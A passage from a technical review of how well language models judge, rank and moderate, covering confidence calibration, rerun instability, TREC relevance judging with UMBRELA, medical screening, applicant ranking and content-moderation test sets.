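Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. For questions about lifespan, the researchers could calculate the true probability of each estimate from official US mortality tables. When an estimate had to fall within one year of the true age at death, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% and the true probability was 92%. If the same holds for moderation or fraud, models will be overconfident on the difficult cases, which most need review.

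On that task, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* also found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons.

Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy, and not all are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic or the exact wording of a book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, while one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident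 in all four categories. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and equally recent model, was right on 55% of questions and had an expected calibration error of 0.34.

The benchmark also compares models with someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, but this comparison is a poor test of calibration. A model that was right on 67% of questions and stated 67% every time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score would be 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right on 67% and scored 0.191. Because the Brier score depends on more than calibration, an operator also needs to see accuracy and ECE.

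### Overconfident judges

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, on judging somebody else's text, a task closer to filtering than answering exam questions is. They used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to problems in reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In each pair one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong, and the model has to pick the correct one.

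Tian and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model for a percentage, read the word probabilities, or ran the same prompt ten times and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority. The table gives some results for the first and third methods.

| Model | Right, single run | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, agreement over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
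| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The weakest model, Mistral Nemo, chose correctly only 20% of the time and had an ECE of 0.74. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain how several models fell below that. Something in the scoring may have exaggerated the gaps for the weaker models.

The paper's own measure, the TH-Score, covers only verdicts near the ends of the confidence scale, normally above 90% or below 10%, because operators are most likely to keep or discard these automatically. Its formula is (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage, where accuracy is the share of these verdicts that is right and percentage is their share of all verdicts. The score is zero when half of these verdicts are right, and it rises as they become more accurate or more numerous. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts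 were in this range and 83% of them were right, so the formula gives about 15. The paper lists 7.55, and its other scores are also about half what the formula gives. Two of its tables also assign some of the same scores to different models. The underlying shares are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B put 43% of its verdicts in this range, and only 54% of those were right.

Combining judges helped, but less than the headline result suggests. Tian and colleagues had one model read the verdicts and explanations of several others and make a final choice. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86% and ECE 0.06, compared with 80% and 0.11 for a simple majority vote. But a majority vote over ten runs of DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 85% and 0.07, a difference in accuracy of only three pairs out of 350.

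Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of final model. Qwen3-235B departed from the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of them. GPT-4o departed from it 118 times and was right in 6, which lowered accuracy to 50%.

### Correcting confidence on one task and using it on another

If a model's confidence is consistently too high, the operator can lower it afterwards. The usual method, temperature scaling, converts a confidence s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides them by a number T and converts the result back. With T = 2.1, 95% becomes 80% and 99% becomes 90%. The operator chooses T using labelled cases. In Hu's moderation tests, this reduced the calibration error of six open models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

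T is chosen to suit one set of cases and may not suit others. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction still works when the task changes. They used 12 small open models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. The judges estimated the probability that answers were correct in eight kinds of task, including mathematics, computer code and summaries. Afrin and Shihab then fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, 1,176 times in all.

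In the main set of 448 transfers, temperature scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score 13% of the time. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the log-odds up or down, worsened it 34% of the time. For four somewhat stronger judges, Platt scaling worsened the score 55% of the time, perhaps because their original confidence needed less correction. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score on average, from 0.232 to about 0.284.

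Labels from the new task were more useful. With only 16 of them, temperature scaling worsened calibration in 9% of transfers. Average ECE still fell only from 0.39 to 0.25, and with 24 items in each test set, the individual estimates are noisy. Sixteen labels would also be of little use to a bank looking for fraud, which is rare.

A correction to a judge's confidence can fail on a new task even if about the same share of answers is correct in both tasks. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation between the difference in these shares and the harm done by carrying the correction over, 0.25 in the main set and 0.09 when they changed the model that wrote the answers. Neither was clearly different from zero. They also explain why similar shares are not enough. Suppose a judge gives half the answers 25% and the other half 75%, and these figures are exactly right on the old task. On the new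 task the pattern is reversed, so answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time. Half of all answers are correct in both tasks, but the confidence is wrong by 50 points on the new one.

Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't solve this either. If every new case looks the same, the judge has to give them all the same probability. The answers might be correct 25% or 75% of the time, and without labels the operator can't tell which. Whatever number the correction produces will be at least 25 points off in one of these two situations.

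### Asking the same question twice

An easy way to check a verdict without labels is to run the model again on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that language models often gave different answers across identical runs, though newer and larger models were more consistent. Later experiments have found the same problem in more capable models.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by having it compare 50 pairs of answers, ten times each. The temperature was set to zero, which is supposed to make the model choose the most probable word every time. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 pairs. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. Yet the same model's answers won the overall comparison in all ten runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a larger effect, with 21.2% of individual outcomes changing on an identical rerun while the overall score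 moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

Averages hide this instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. They are adequate for comparing two products, but they don't help a person whose account was given a different verdict. However, both experiments used comparisons between answers, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* warns that yes-or-no classification needs its own measurement. The open models Hu tested, which simply decided whether to flag, had almost identical error rates when he repeated the test.

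Rewording the prompt can change how often a model gives a usable answer. Afrin and Shihab asked for the same probability in three wordings, and the share of replies without a readable number ranged from 1.8% to 10.7%. For one judge, Gemma 2, it reached 59% under one wording. They had decided beforehand to record such replies as 50%. An operator who did the same without logging which replies were affected would mistake formatting failures for uncertainty.

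A model can reverse its choice when the options are reordered, yet be highly confident both times. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models choose which of two passages better answered a search query, then swapped the passages and asked again. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs, depending on the model and the data. In about three-quarters of these contradictions, the model assigned more than 95% probability to its choice both times.

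A model's judgment also depends on how the question is asked. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that LLM judges often scored one answer higher when rating the two separately, then preferred the other in a direct comparison.

A model that passes all these checks may still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its exact rating 97% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92% of the time, but Llama's ratings agreed less with people's than Qwen's did, and on mathematics their correlation with human ratings was 0.03. In the JudgeBench experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 also nearly always repeated its choice, even when the choice was wrong, which is why its ECE over ten runs was so high.

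### Whether the written reason produced the verdict

A written reason is faithful if it describes what led to the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes an easier test, in which a second model checks whether the reason logically supports the verdict. This test would catch a reason that argues for acquittal when the verdict is guilty, but not an invented reason that supports the verdict, like the unsupported claims in Meta's moderation experiments.

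Writing a reason affects the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way* reports that judges gave less consistent judgments, on both easy and hard questions, when they were told to answer without explaining themselves. But an explanation can influence a verdict and still leave out much of what determined it.

A more direct way to test a model's stated reason is to change the case and run the model again. Suppose a model flags an account because, it says, the user asked followers for gift cards in two posts. If the operator deletes those posts and the flag remains, the posts weren't necessary for the flag. If the operator instead changes something missing from the stated reason, such as the country in the profile, and the flag disappears, the reason was incomplete. Yu and colleagues made this second kind of change when they swapped the order of passages. An explanation based only on the passages' content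 would have left out their order, which decided the choice in many pairs. The operator would need to run each version several times, since a single changed verdict could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Referring uncertain cases to people works when a model's low confidence picks out its errors. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a language model and human annotators judged which of two stories was more like a third, and both rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the model's confidence was 2 or 3, it agreed with people no more often than chance, so those verdicts were worth referring. When both the model and the annotator were highly confident, they agreed at least about 95% of the time. But the model rated its confidence 5 in most cases, including some that people found unclear, where agreement was as low as 67%.

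Hu measured what happens when people take over the half of moderation decisions in which a model is least confident. The error rate on the remaining half fell for every model, but by very different amounts, and good calibration didn't guarantee a good result. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models in his main ranking. Its error rate on the cases left to it fell from 32% with no referral to about 25%, averaged over all possible amounts of referral. Gemma 2 9B had a higher ECE, but its error rate fell from 17% to about 8% because it made most of its mistakes when it was less confident.

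The plan fails when the model is as confident in its errors as in its correct verdicts. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 4B assigned an average probability of 98.7% to its label when it correctly judged a passage relevant and 98.9% when it wrongly did so. No threshold would separate these groups well. Omar (2025) found that even the most accurate models were hardly more confident in right answers to clinical questions than in wrong ones. Accurate moderation filters can also make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that safety filters make with over 90% confidence, and Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate filters in the comparison, made them at a substantially higher rate than the paper's own model.

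Correcting the confidence scores doesn't help if the operator refers the least confident half of cases. Temperature scaling lowers scores of 99% and 95% but keeps the first above the second, so the same half is referred. With a fixed threshold, correction can even do harm. Afrin and Shihab accepted every verdict with confidence of at least 50% and assigned each referral a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed so many scores below the threshold that the share of verdicts accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73. An operator who corrects the scores therefore also has to choose a new threshold.

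A model's contradictions may signal errors better than its confidence does. Suppose an operator had sent people every pair on which Yu and colleagues' models changed their choice when the order of the pair was swapped. With Qwen3 8B on the 2019 data, people would have reviewed 45% of the pairs, and the model would have decided the rest, getting 4% of all pairs wrong. With Llama 3.2 3B, people would have reviewed 32%, and the model would have gotten 10% of all pairs wrong. This is a lot of human work, and it can't catch errors that the model repeats in both orders. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) proposes learning a confidence estimate with guarantees about agreement with people. That would make referral more predictable, though people can agree with a wrong verdict.

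Even when a model's confidence score is fairly good, reviewing only its uncertain verdicts can miss most of its errors. Suppose a model gives 10,000 verdicts. It is confident about 9,000, of which 5% are wrong, and uncertain about 1,000, of which 40% are wrong. Analysts who review every uncertain verdict can correct 400 errors, but they miss the 450 among the confident ones. A random sample of 200 confident verdicts would include about 10 of those errors.

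## Experiments on language models that judge and rank search results

The relevance of a search result is harder to check than whether a payment is fraudulent, because relevance depends on what the searcher wanted, while a payment is fraudulent or honest even if no one finds out. Researchers therefore compare a model's judgments of search results with those of people who have read the same documents.

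### How TREC compares search systems

A relevance judgment is a verdict on whether a document answers a search. The best-known collections of these judgments come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. Soboroff (2024) explains the method in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The organisers fix a set of documents and a list of search needs, called topics. Each team runs its search system on the topics and submits the ranked results, known as a run. Nobody can read millions of documents for every topic, so NIST pools the top results from all the runs, and its assessors judge only those. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. The judging usually takes six contractors two to four weeks.

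The judgments are the answer key for scoring each run. One common score, nDCG, is higher when a run puts the most relevant documents first. In one version, a document with grade g in position i earns g / log₂(i + 1) points, so a grade of 3 earns 3 points in first place and 1.5 in third. The total is divided by the highest total possible. nDCG@20 covers only the first 20 results.

To compare two answer keys, such as one from people and one from a language model, researchers score every run with both and check whether the runs come out in the same order. They usually measure this with Kendall's tau:

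τ = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap places is (1 − τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.9 means the two keys disagree about which run is better in 5% of pairs.

### Agreeing on systems while disagreeing on documents

Suppose three search systems each return ten documents for the same query, with no overlap, and two judges read all 30.

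| System | Strict judge accepts | Lenient judge accepts | Both accept | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 9 | 12 |

Both judges rank A first, B second and C third, so τ is 1. Yet they disagree on 12 of the 30 documents. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (The judges agree on 60% of documents and would agree on 48% by chance, and 0.12 / 0.52 is 0.23.)

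A developer choosing between the systems could use either judge. But if the operator of system C used the lenient judge as a filter, a searcher who wanted what the strict judge would accept would lose one of the two documents she wanted and get three she didn't. A high τ is therefore good evidence that a judge can identify which system is better on average, but weak evidence that it is right about any one document.

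People disagree about relevance too. Soboroff cites a 1998 experiment by Ellen Voorhees in which disagreements between human judges hardly affected the ranking of the search systems.

### The UMBRELA study

Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of Bing's method. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues tested UMBRELA in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), using 77 runs from 19 teams during TREC 2024. The collection held about 113.5 million passages, and the 301 topics came from recent Bing searches. The researchers gathered the topics shortly before the deadline, so that the model was unlikely to have seen judgments on them in training.

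UMBRELA had GPT-4o grade each passage from 0 to 3. A passage unrelated to the query gets 0, one that seems related but contains no part of an answer gets 1, one with an unclear or partly buried answer gets 2, and one devoted to the query that answers it at least partly gets 3. The model graded passages for all 301 topics, but NIST's assessors had time for far fewer. On one set of topics, they judged the whole pool without help. On a second set, they judged only the passages that UMBRELA had graded 1 or higher, without seeing the grades. On a third set, they also judged only those passages, but they could see the grades.

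The table compares UMBRELA's ranking of the runs with the assessors' ranking, using nDCG@20.

| How the assessors worked | Topics | τ for whole runs | Average τ within one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| After filtering, grades hidden | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| After filtering, grades shown | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

A τ of 0.890 means that judgments from UMBRELA and the unaided assessors put about 5% or 6% of pairs of runs in opposite orders. On a single topic, the figure was about 22%. Errors on individual topics partly cancel out when scores are averaged, and the correlation for whole runs fell to 0.768 when Upadhyay and colleagues used only nine topics at a time. Scores that included results further down the list gave higher correlations, up to 0.944 for nDCG@100.

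Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments can replace fully manual ones for comparing whole runs in evaluations like TREC. They also found no sign that adding people produced better rankings of runs, so they saw no obvious benefit to the extra cost. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker because they had to compare assisted and unassisted judgments on different topics, which would produce somewhat different rankings even if the same people judged both sets in the same way.

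The assessors may also have adjusted their judgments toward the model's. In the last column of the table, agreement within a topic was highest when they could see UMBRELA's grades, although the change of topics could explain some of the difference.

### Where people were stricter

On the topics that people judged without help, UMBRELA gave one of the top two grades to an average of 110 passages per topic, while the assessors gave one of those grades to an average of 84. UMBRELA gave the top grade to about 890 passages in all. The assessors gave the top grade to only 263 of these and a lower grade of 2 to another 384.

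Upadhyay and colleagues think one reason is that the model drew inferences that people would consider unwarranted. For a query about how to dispose of electronic devices, it gave the top grade to a document on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor judged irrelevant. The stricter grade was not always right, however. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman Empire, the model gave the top grade to a set of clues that described him without naming him. The assessor marked the passage as not relevant, although the model had correctly identified him. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA rejected the document, and the researchers agreed with UMBRELA.

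The study lacked the resources to have two people judge the same topics independently, so it can't show whether UMBRELA's judgments differ from an assessor's more than another assessor's would.

Yu and colleagues found the same leniency in their four small models, which they tested on older TREC data with the same four grades. Depending on the model and the year, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than people did and 5% to 12% lower. Most of these errors were modest, and irrelevant passages got a middling grade but seldom the top one. An operator could offset a uniform upward shift by raising the threshold, but that wouldn't stop the models from contradicting themselves when the order of two passages changed. They did this on nearly a third of pairs, even when one passage was among the best and the other was irrelevant.

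A passage's length also affected its grade. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning, and used the same model to check that the meaning was unchanged. Shortened versions consistently got lower grades. Lengthening tended to raise the grades of low-graded passages, but could lower the grade of a highly relevant one. Changing active voice to passive made little difference.

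### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff, who also co-wrote the UMBRELA study, objects to using a language model's judgments as the answer key, however well they correlate with people's. His article gives his own views rather than NIST's. He argues that judging relevance and retrieving documents are the same problem, because both require predicting which documents answer the search. An evaluation based on a model's judgments therefore measures how closely each search system resembles that model, and no system can score higher than a copy of the model.

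Suppose a topic has five relevant documents. The judging model labels five documents as relevant, but it wrongly includes one and misses another that is relevant. Scored against these labels, a search system that returns the five relevant documents gets 4 out of 5, while a system that repeats the judge's mistakes gets 5 out of 5. As search systems improve, more of their apparent errors will be the judge's mistakes. Soboroff expects that a new, better model would score worse than the old one that produced the labels.

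He acknowledges that human judgments impose a ceiling too. Assessors make mistakes, and a second assessor scored against the first would get less than full marks. He accepts this ceiling because search systems are supposed to help people, so they should aim for human performance. He also allows that a model could write a useful answer key if it knew more than the systems under test, for example because people had given it some judgments on the same topics.

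One of Soboroff's own experiments, from 2001, shows how an automatic judge can fail at the top of the ranking. He labelled random documents from the pool as relevant and scored the systems against those labels, which made the best systems look like the worst. A later paper explained that a random choice favours documents that many systems had found, whereas the best systems did well by finding documents that others had missed. In one year's TREC data, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one.

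### Clarke and Dietz's reanalysis

Clarke and Dietz re-examined the UMBRELA data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024, last revised January 2026). Both had contributed to the 2023 paper by Faggioli and colleagues, which reported a similar correlation of 0.86 for the older GPT-3.5 but still advised against abandoning human judges.

Their main statistical objection is that the overall correlation includes many pairs of systems that any judge could put in order. τ was about 0.85 among the best 60 of 75 systems but only 0.51 among the best 20, which means that people and UMBRELA disagreed on about a quarter of those pairs. People ranked UMBRELA's top system fifth, and UMBRELA ranked people's top system sixth.

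A judge can achieve a high overall τ even if it cannot tell the best systems apart. With 75 systems there are 2,775 pairs, and only 190 of them compare two of the best 20. If a judge ordered those 20 at random and got every other pair right, about 95 pairs would be wrong and τ would still be 0.93. Researchers who want to show that a new method beats the best existing ones depend on those 190 pairs.

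Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement about the top systems may be due to chance, because people judged only 27 topics. The best systems have similar scores, so two teams of human assessors might also rank many of them in a different order. Without a second set of human judgments, nobody can say how far 0.51 falls below the agreement between human teams.

Clarke and Dietz's other objection is circularity, or using the same kind of model to produce the results and to grade them. They simulated every team using UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results before submitting them. By the assessors' judgments, this consistently improved the results, which is good evidence that a language model can be a useful ranker. But it made UMBRELA unreliable as a judge. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people. The correlation between the two rankings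 fell to 0.63 among the best 60 systems and to −0.40 among the best five, where they disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. The negative figure matters less than the inflated scores, since the reordering had made the best systems so alike that any judge would struggle to rank them. Clarke and Dietz also showed that a developer can build a system that scores far higher with the automatic judge than with people.

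The simulation also shows that Soboroff's ceiling matters little for a system well below a perfect score, which has plenty of room to improve before reaching it. Once a team builds the judge into its system, the system reaches the ceiling immediately, and further improvements that people would notice no longer raise its score.

### Replies and newer results

Defenders of automatic judging can answer that Upadhyay and colleagues limited their claim to whole runs in TREC-style evaluations, so disagreement on individual documents doesn't refute it. They can also point out that UMBRELA graded about eleven times as many topics as the assessors could judge without help, and that averaging over more topics makes a ranking more stable. An automatic judge can also grade documents that weren't in the original pool, which answers the part of Soboroff's objection about unjudged documents. But it can't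 correct its own wrong grades, and adding topics won't average out a bias that affects all of them.

Much the same team repeated the comparison a year later with longer, more complicated searches. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) combined the grades of several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that the automatic method can reliably replace human judges for comparing whole runs, though with more variation on individual topics.

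Their published nDCG@30 scores on 22 topics show that people and models picked the same ten best runs out of 46 and put the same two first. Within those ten, they disagreed on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs. This gives a τ of 0.51, the same as Clarke and Dietz found for their best 20. However, the human scores of the runs in fourth to ninth place differed by less than 0.013, so many of these disagreements are between runs of practically equal quality.

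Agreement on individual passages was much lower. In a separate TREC 2025 task, five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic judgments on a scale from 0 to 4. The best set, from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, matched the human grade 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. One set from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from GPT-5 each matched 29% of the time. A near miss, such as 3 instead of 4, counts as a complete disagreement in these figures. But another set matched the human grade 32% of the time with a kappa of 0, which means no agreement beyond chance, so 34% is less impressive than it might look on a five-point scale.

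How well automatic and human judgments agree on rankings also depends on the measure used. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises experiments in which automatic judgments ranked search systems much as human judgments did when the measure was nDCG, but not when it was precision or recall in the first ten results. Precision and recall are closer to what matters in a filter, which either shows a document or does not.

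*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a compromise in which people judge only the cases where the model's confidence is low. This is as risky in search as in moderation, because people wouldn't check the model's confident errors. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) proposes a safer division of work, in which developers use the model's noisy verdicts to choose the most promising versions of a search system and people then evaluate those versions. A mistake by the model could still eliminate a good version early, but it couldn't by itself make a bad one look best.

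### Screening studies for medical reviews

Some searchers need every relevant document, not just a few good ones. Researchers conducting a systematic review in medicine try to find all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combine their results. They may have to read thousands of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant. A language model can discard many of these, but a study it wrongly discards is left out of the review, and the researchers have no reason to look for it.

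On the TREC 2024 topics where UMBRELA filtered passages, it removed those it graded 0, which cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. The assessors never saw the removed passages, so their judgments can't show how many good ones were lost. To measure recall, researchers need a set in which people have screened every abstract. If the set comes from a published review, they also need to consider whether that review's list of studies was in the model's training data.

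Suppose a search finds 5,000 abstracts, 50 of which belong in the review, and the model keeps 1,000, including 48 of the 50. Reviewers have 80% fewer abstracts to read, and recall is 96%. But if a model misses each relevant study with a probability of 4%, independently of the others, a review with ten relevant studies still has a 34% chance of losing at least one.

Recall also counts every study equally, though some affect a review's result far more than others. Suppose nine small trials with 200 patients each find that a drug prevents 4 deaths per 100 patients, and one large trial with 1,800 patients finds no benefit. Weighted by number of patients, the ten trials together show 2 deaths prevented per 100. If the model discards the large trial, its recall is 90%, but the review reports twice the true benefit. A good test of a screening model should therefore list the studies the model missed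 and recalculate the review's result without them.

The leniency that is a problem when models judge search systems is useful here, because a model that keeps too much misses fewer relevant studies. But a model can be lenient overall and still reject many relevant items. When Yu and colleagues asked for a simple yes or no, the models wrongly rejected between 2% and 11% of all passages. If a quarter of the passages were relevant, the 11% would be 44% of the relevant ones.

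Review authors could require both a person and the model to reject an abstract before discarding it. This would help less if both tend to miss the same badly written abstracts. A person would still have to read every abstract, though the model could replace a second reader.

### Ranking job applicants

An employer who asks a language model to rank applicants may interview only the first few, so a low rank has much the same effect as a rejection. Rejected applicants have sued over such systems, but most never learn how the system ranked them. Nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so there is also no agreed way to check the ranking.

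Researchers can still test for discrimination without knowing who the best applicant is. In a name audit, they submit the same CV many times and change only the name, using names that employers associate with different sexes or ethnic groups. Any consistent difference in rank must come from the name. The audit needs many CVs, names and job descriptions, and it should vary the order of the applicants, since order alone can change a model's choice. A model could pass the audit and still discriminate through other details, such as a school, an address or a gap in employment.

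A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in who reaches the top of a ranking. Suppose two equally qualified groups have scores with the same bell-shaped spread, but the model scores one group lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the employer keeps everyone who scores above the favoured group's average, 50% of the favoured group and 42% of the other get through. If the threshold admits only the top 5% of the favoured group, 3.3% of the other group get through, about two-thirds the rate. An audit that reports only average scores would not show this, so researchers should measure the difference at the length of shortlist that employers actually use.

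Applicants also use language models to write their CVs, and a ranker might favour text written by a model. Clarke and Dietz cite search experiments by Balog and colleagues in which language models acting as judges clearly favoured systems that used language models to rank results. But according to Yu and colleagues, Balog and colleagues found in the same work no general preference for text written by a language model, even when the judge and the writer belonged to the same model family.

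Researchers could test this with CVs by having a model rewrite each one without changing the facts, then comparing the ranks of the two versions. Both versions would need to be the same length. The small models gave short search passages lower scores, and if a ranker did the same with CVs, longer rewrites would make it appear to prefer machine-written text. A person would also need to check that the rewriting hadn't added any skills or experience.

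### Live search services

A live search service has no complete list of relevant documents for each query, so its operator can't calculate recall directly. Even TREC's lists are incomplete. Soboroff notes that in enormous collections, assessors can easily find thousands of relevant documents and still worry that they haven't found them all. TREC measures recall as the share of known relevant documents that a system finds, so missing a document that no team retrieved doesn't lower any team's score.

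Live services also differ from TREC in ways that a high τ doesn't reflect. Their documents and queries change constantly, and two people who type the same words may want different things. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* warns that results from offline tests, especially those that rely only on language models as judges, may not hold in a live service.

Clicks don't provide the missing information, because users can't click on a document that the service didn't show. An elusion test wouldn't help much either, because finding relevant documents on the web by random sampling is as hard as finding missed frauds among payments.

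An operator can still compare two rankers by having people judge the documents that only one of them puts on the first page. This shows which ranker finds more relevant documents, but not how many relevant documents both leave out. A bank can compare two fraud filters in the same way.

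## Experiments on language models that moderate content and look for fraud

Verdicts on posts and payments can be as hard to check as relevance judgments, because moderation policies leave room for interpretation and researchers seldom have proof of which payments were frauds. Before testing a model, researchers have to decide which cases to include and whose answers to treat as correct.

### How researchers build a moderation test set

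The most realistic method is to take posts at random from a platform. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, before Twitter became X. They covered eight languages and, separately, four countries where most tweets were in English. For each language and country, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted towards those with the most early likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000.

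Three trained native speakers read each tweet and labelled it hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. An insult that didn't target a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, counted as offensive but not hateful. The researchers hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed one had to redo the batch.

Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, so a random sample of 30,000 tweets in one language contains about 87 hateful ones, which is too few to measure recall precisely. If a model finds 70 of the 87, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 87%.

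Curated test sets avoid this problem by including far more violations. For *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, of which 823 (55%) were "risky". They work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable content. Their three categories were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which alcohol brands, for example, need to avoid. Professional reviewers labelled the videos, and a senior colleague checked a large sample of the labels.

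Experts often disagree about what violates a policy. In the Twitter study, agreement beyond chance was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. A majority vote settled most labels. The annotators discussed tweets with no majority, and the lead researcher reviewed every tweet that anyone had called hateful. In one analysis of 423 tweets labeled hateful, all three annotators had independently chosen that label for 103, and only one had chosen it for another 169. A model that calls one of those 169 tweets harmless is marked wrong, even though two of the three trained native speakers hadn't called it hateful either.

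Scoring against a majority vote also favours the annotators who cast it. Suppose three annotators and a model are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Each annotator matches the majority 91% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it, but the model matches it only 88% of the time. A fair comparison needs people who did not label the test set.

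### Models and trained moderators on the same items

Levi and colleagues gave six models the text, transcript and images or video of the first minute of each video. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for each category.

| | Wrongful flags (677 safe videos) | Misses (823 risky videos) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 47 | about 143 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 154 | about 19 |
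| Llama 3.2 11B | about 105 | about 116 |
| Professional reviewers | about 13 | about 25 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer risky videos than the reviewers, but it wrongly flagged about twelve times as many safe ones. GPT-4o wrongly flagged fewer videos but missed far more risky ones, including about 100 videos of death, injury or conflict. Both models made between 170 and 190 errors, so an overall accuracy figure would not show this difference. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

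*Moderating Harm* (2025) compared versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini with human reviewers on 5,080 YouTube comments. Gemini suited platforms that could tolerate more wrongful flags, while Claude suited those that most wanted to avoid mistakes. All three models flagged the same comment against the reviewers' judgment only 12 times. A platform that removed a comment only when all three agreed would therefore wrongly remove very few, but it would leave up every harmful comment that even one model missed.

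The results on ordinary tweets were much worse. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, against their annotators' final labels. It had high recall but very low precision. It also returned only a label and no score, so an operator could not set a stricter threshold.

They also tested trained classifiers, choosing the best for each language. These do return scores, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. If a platform removed that 3.2% from a million tweets, it would take down 32,000, of which about 1,450, or less than 5%, would be hateful.

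In his comparison of moderation models, Hu found that general-purpose models flagged an average of 33% of harmless items. All four dedicated safety models he tested had lower rates, but they could miss more violations of kinds they weren't designed to cover.

### Quotation, sarcasm, language and dialect

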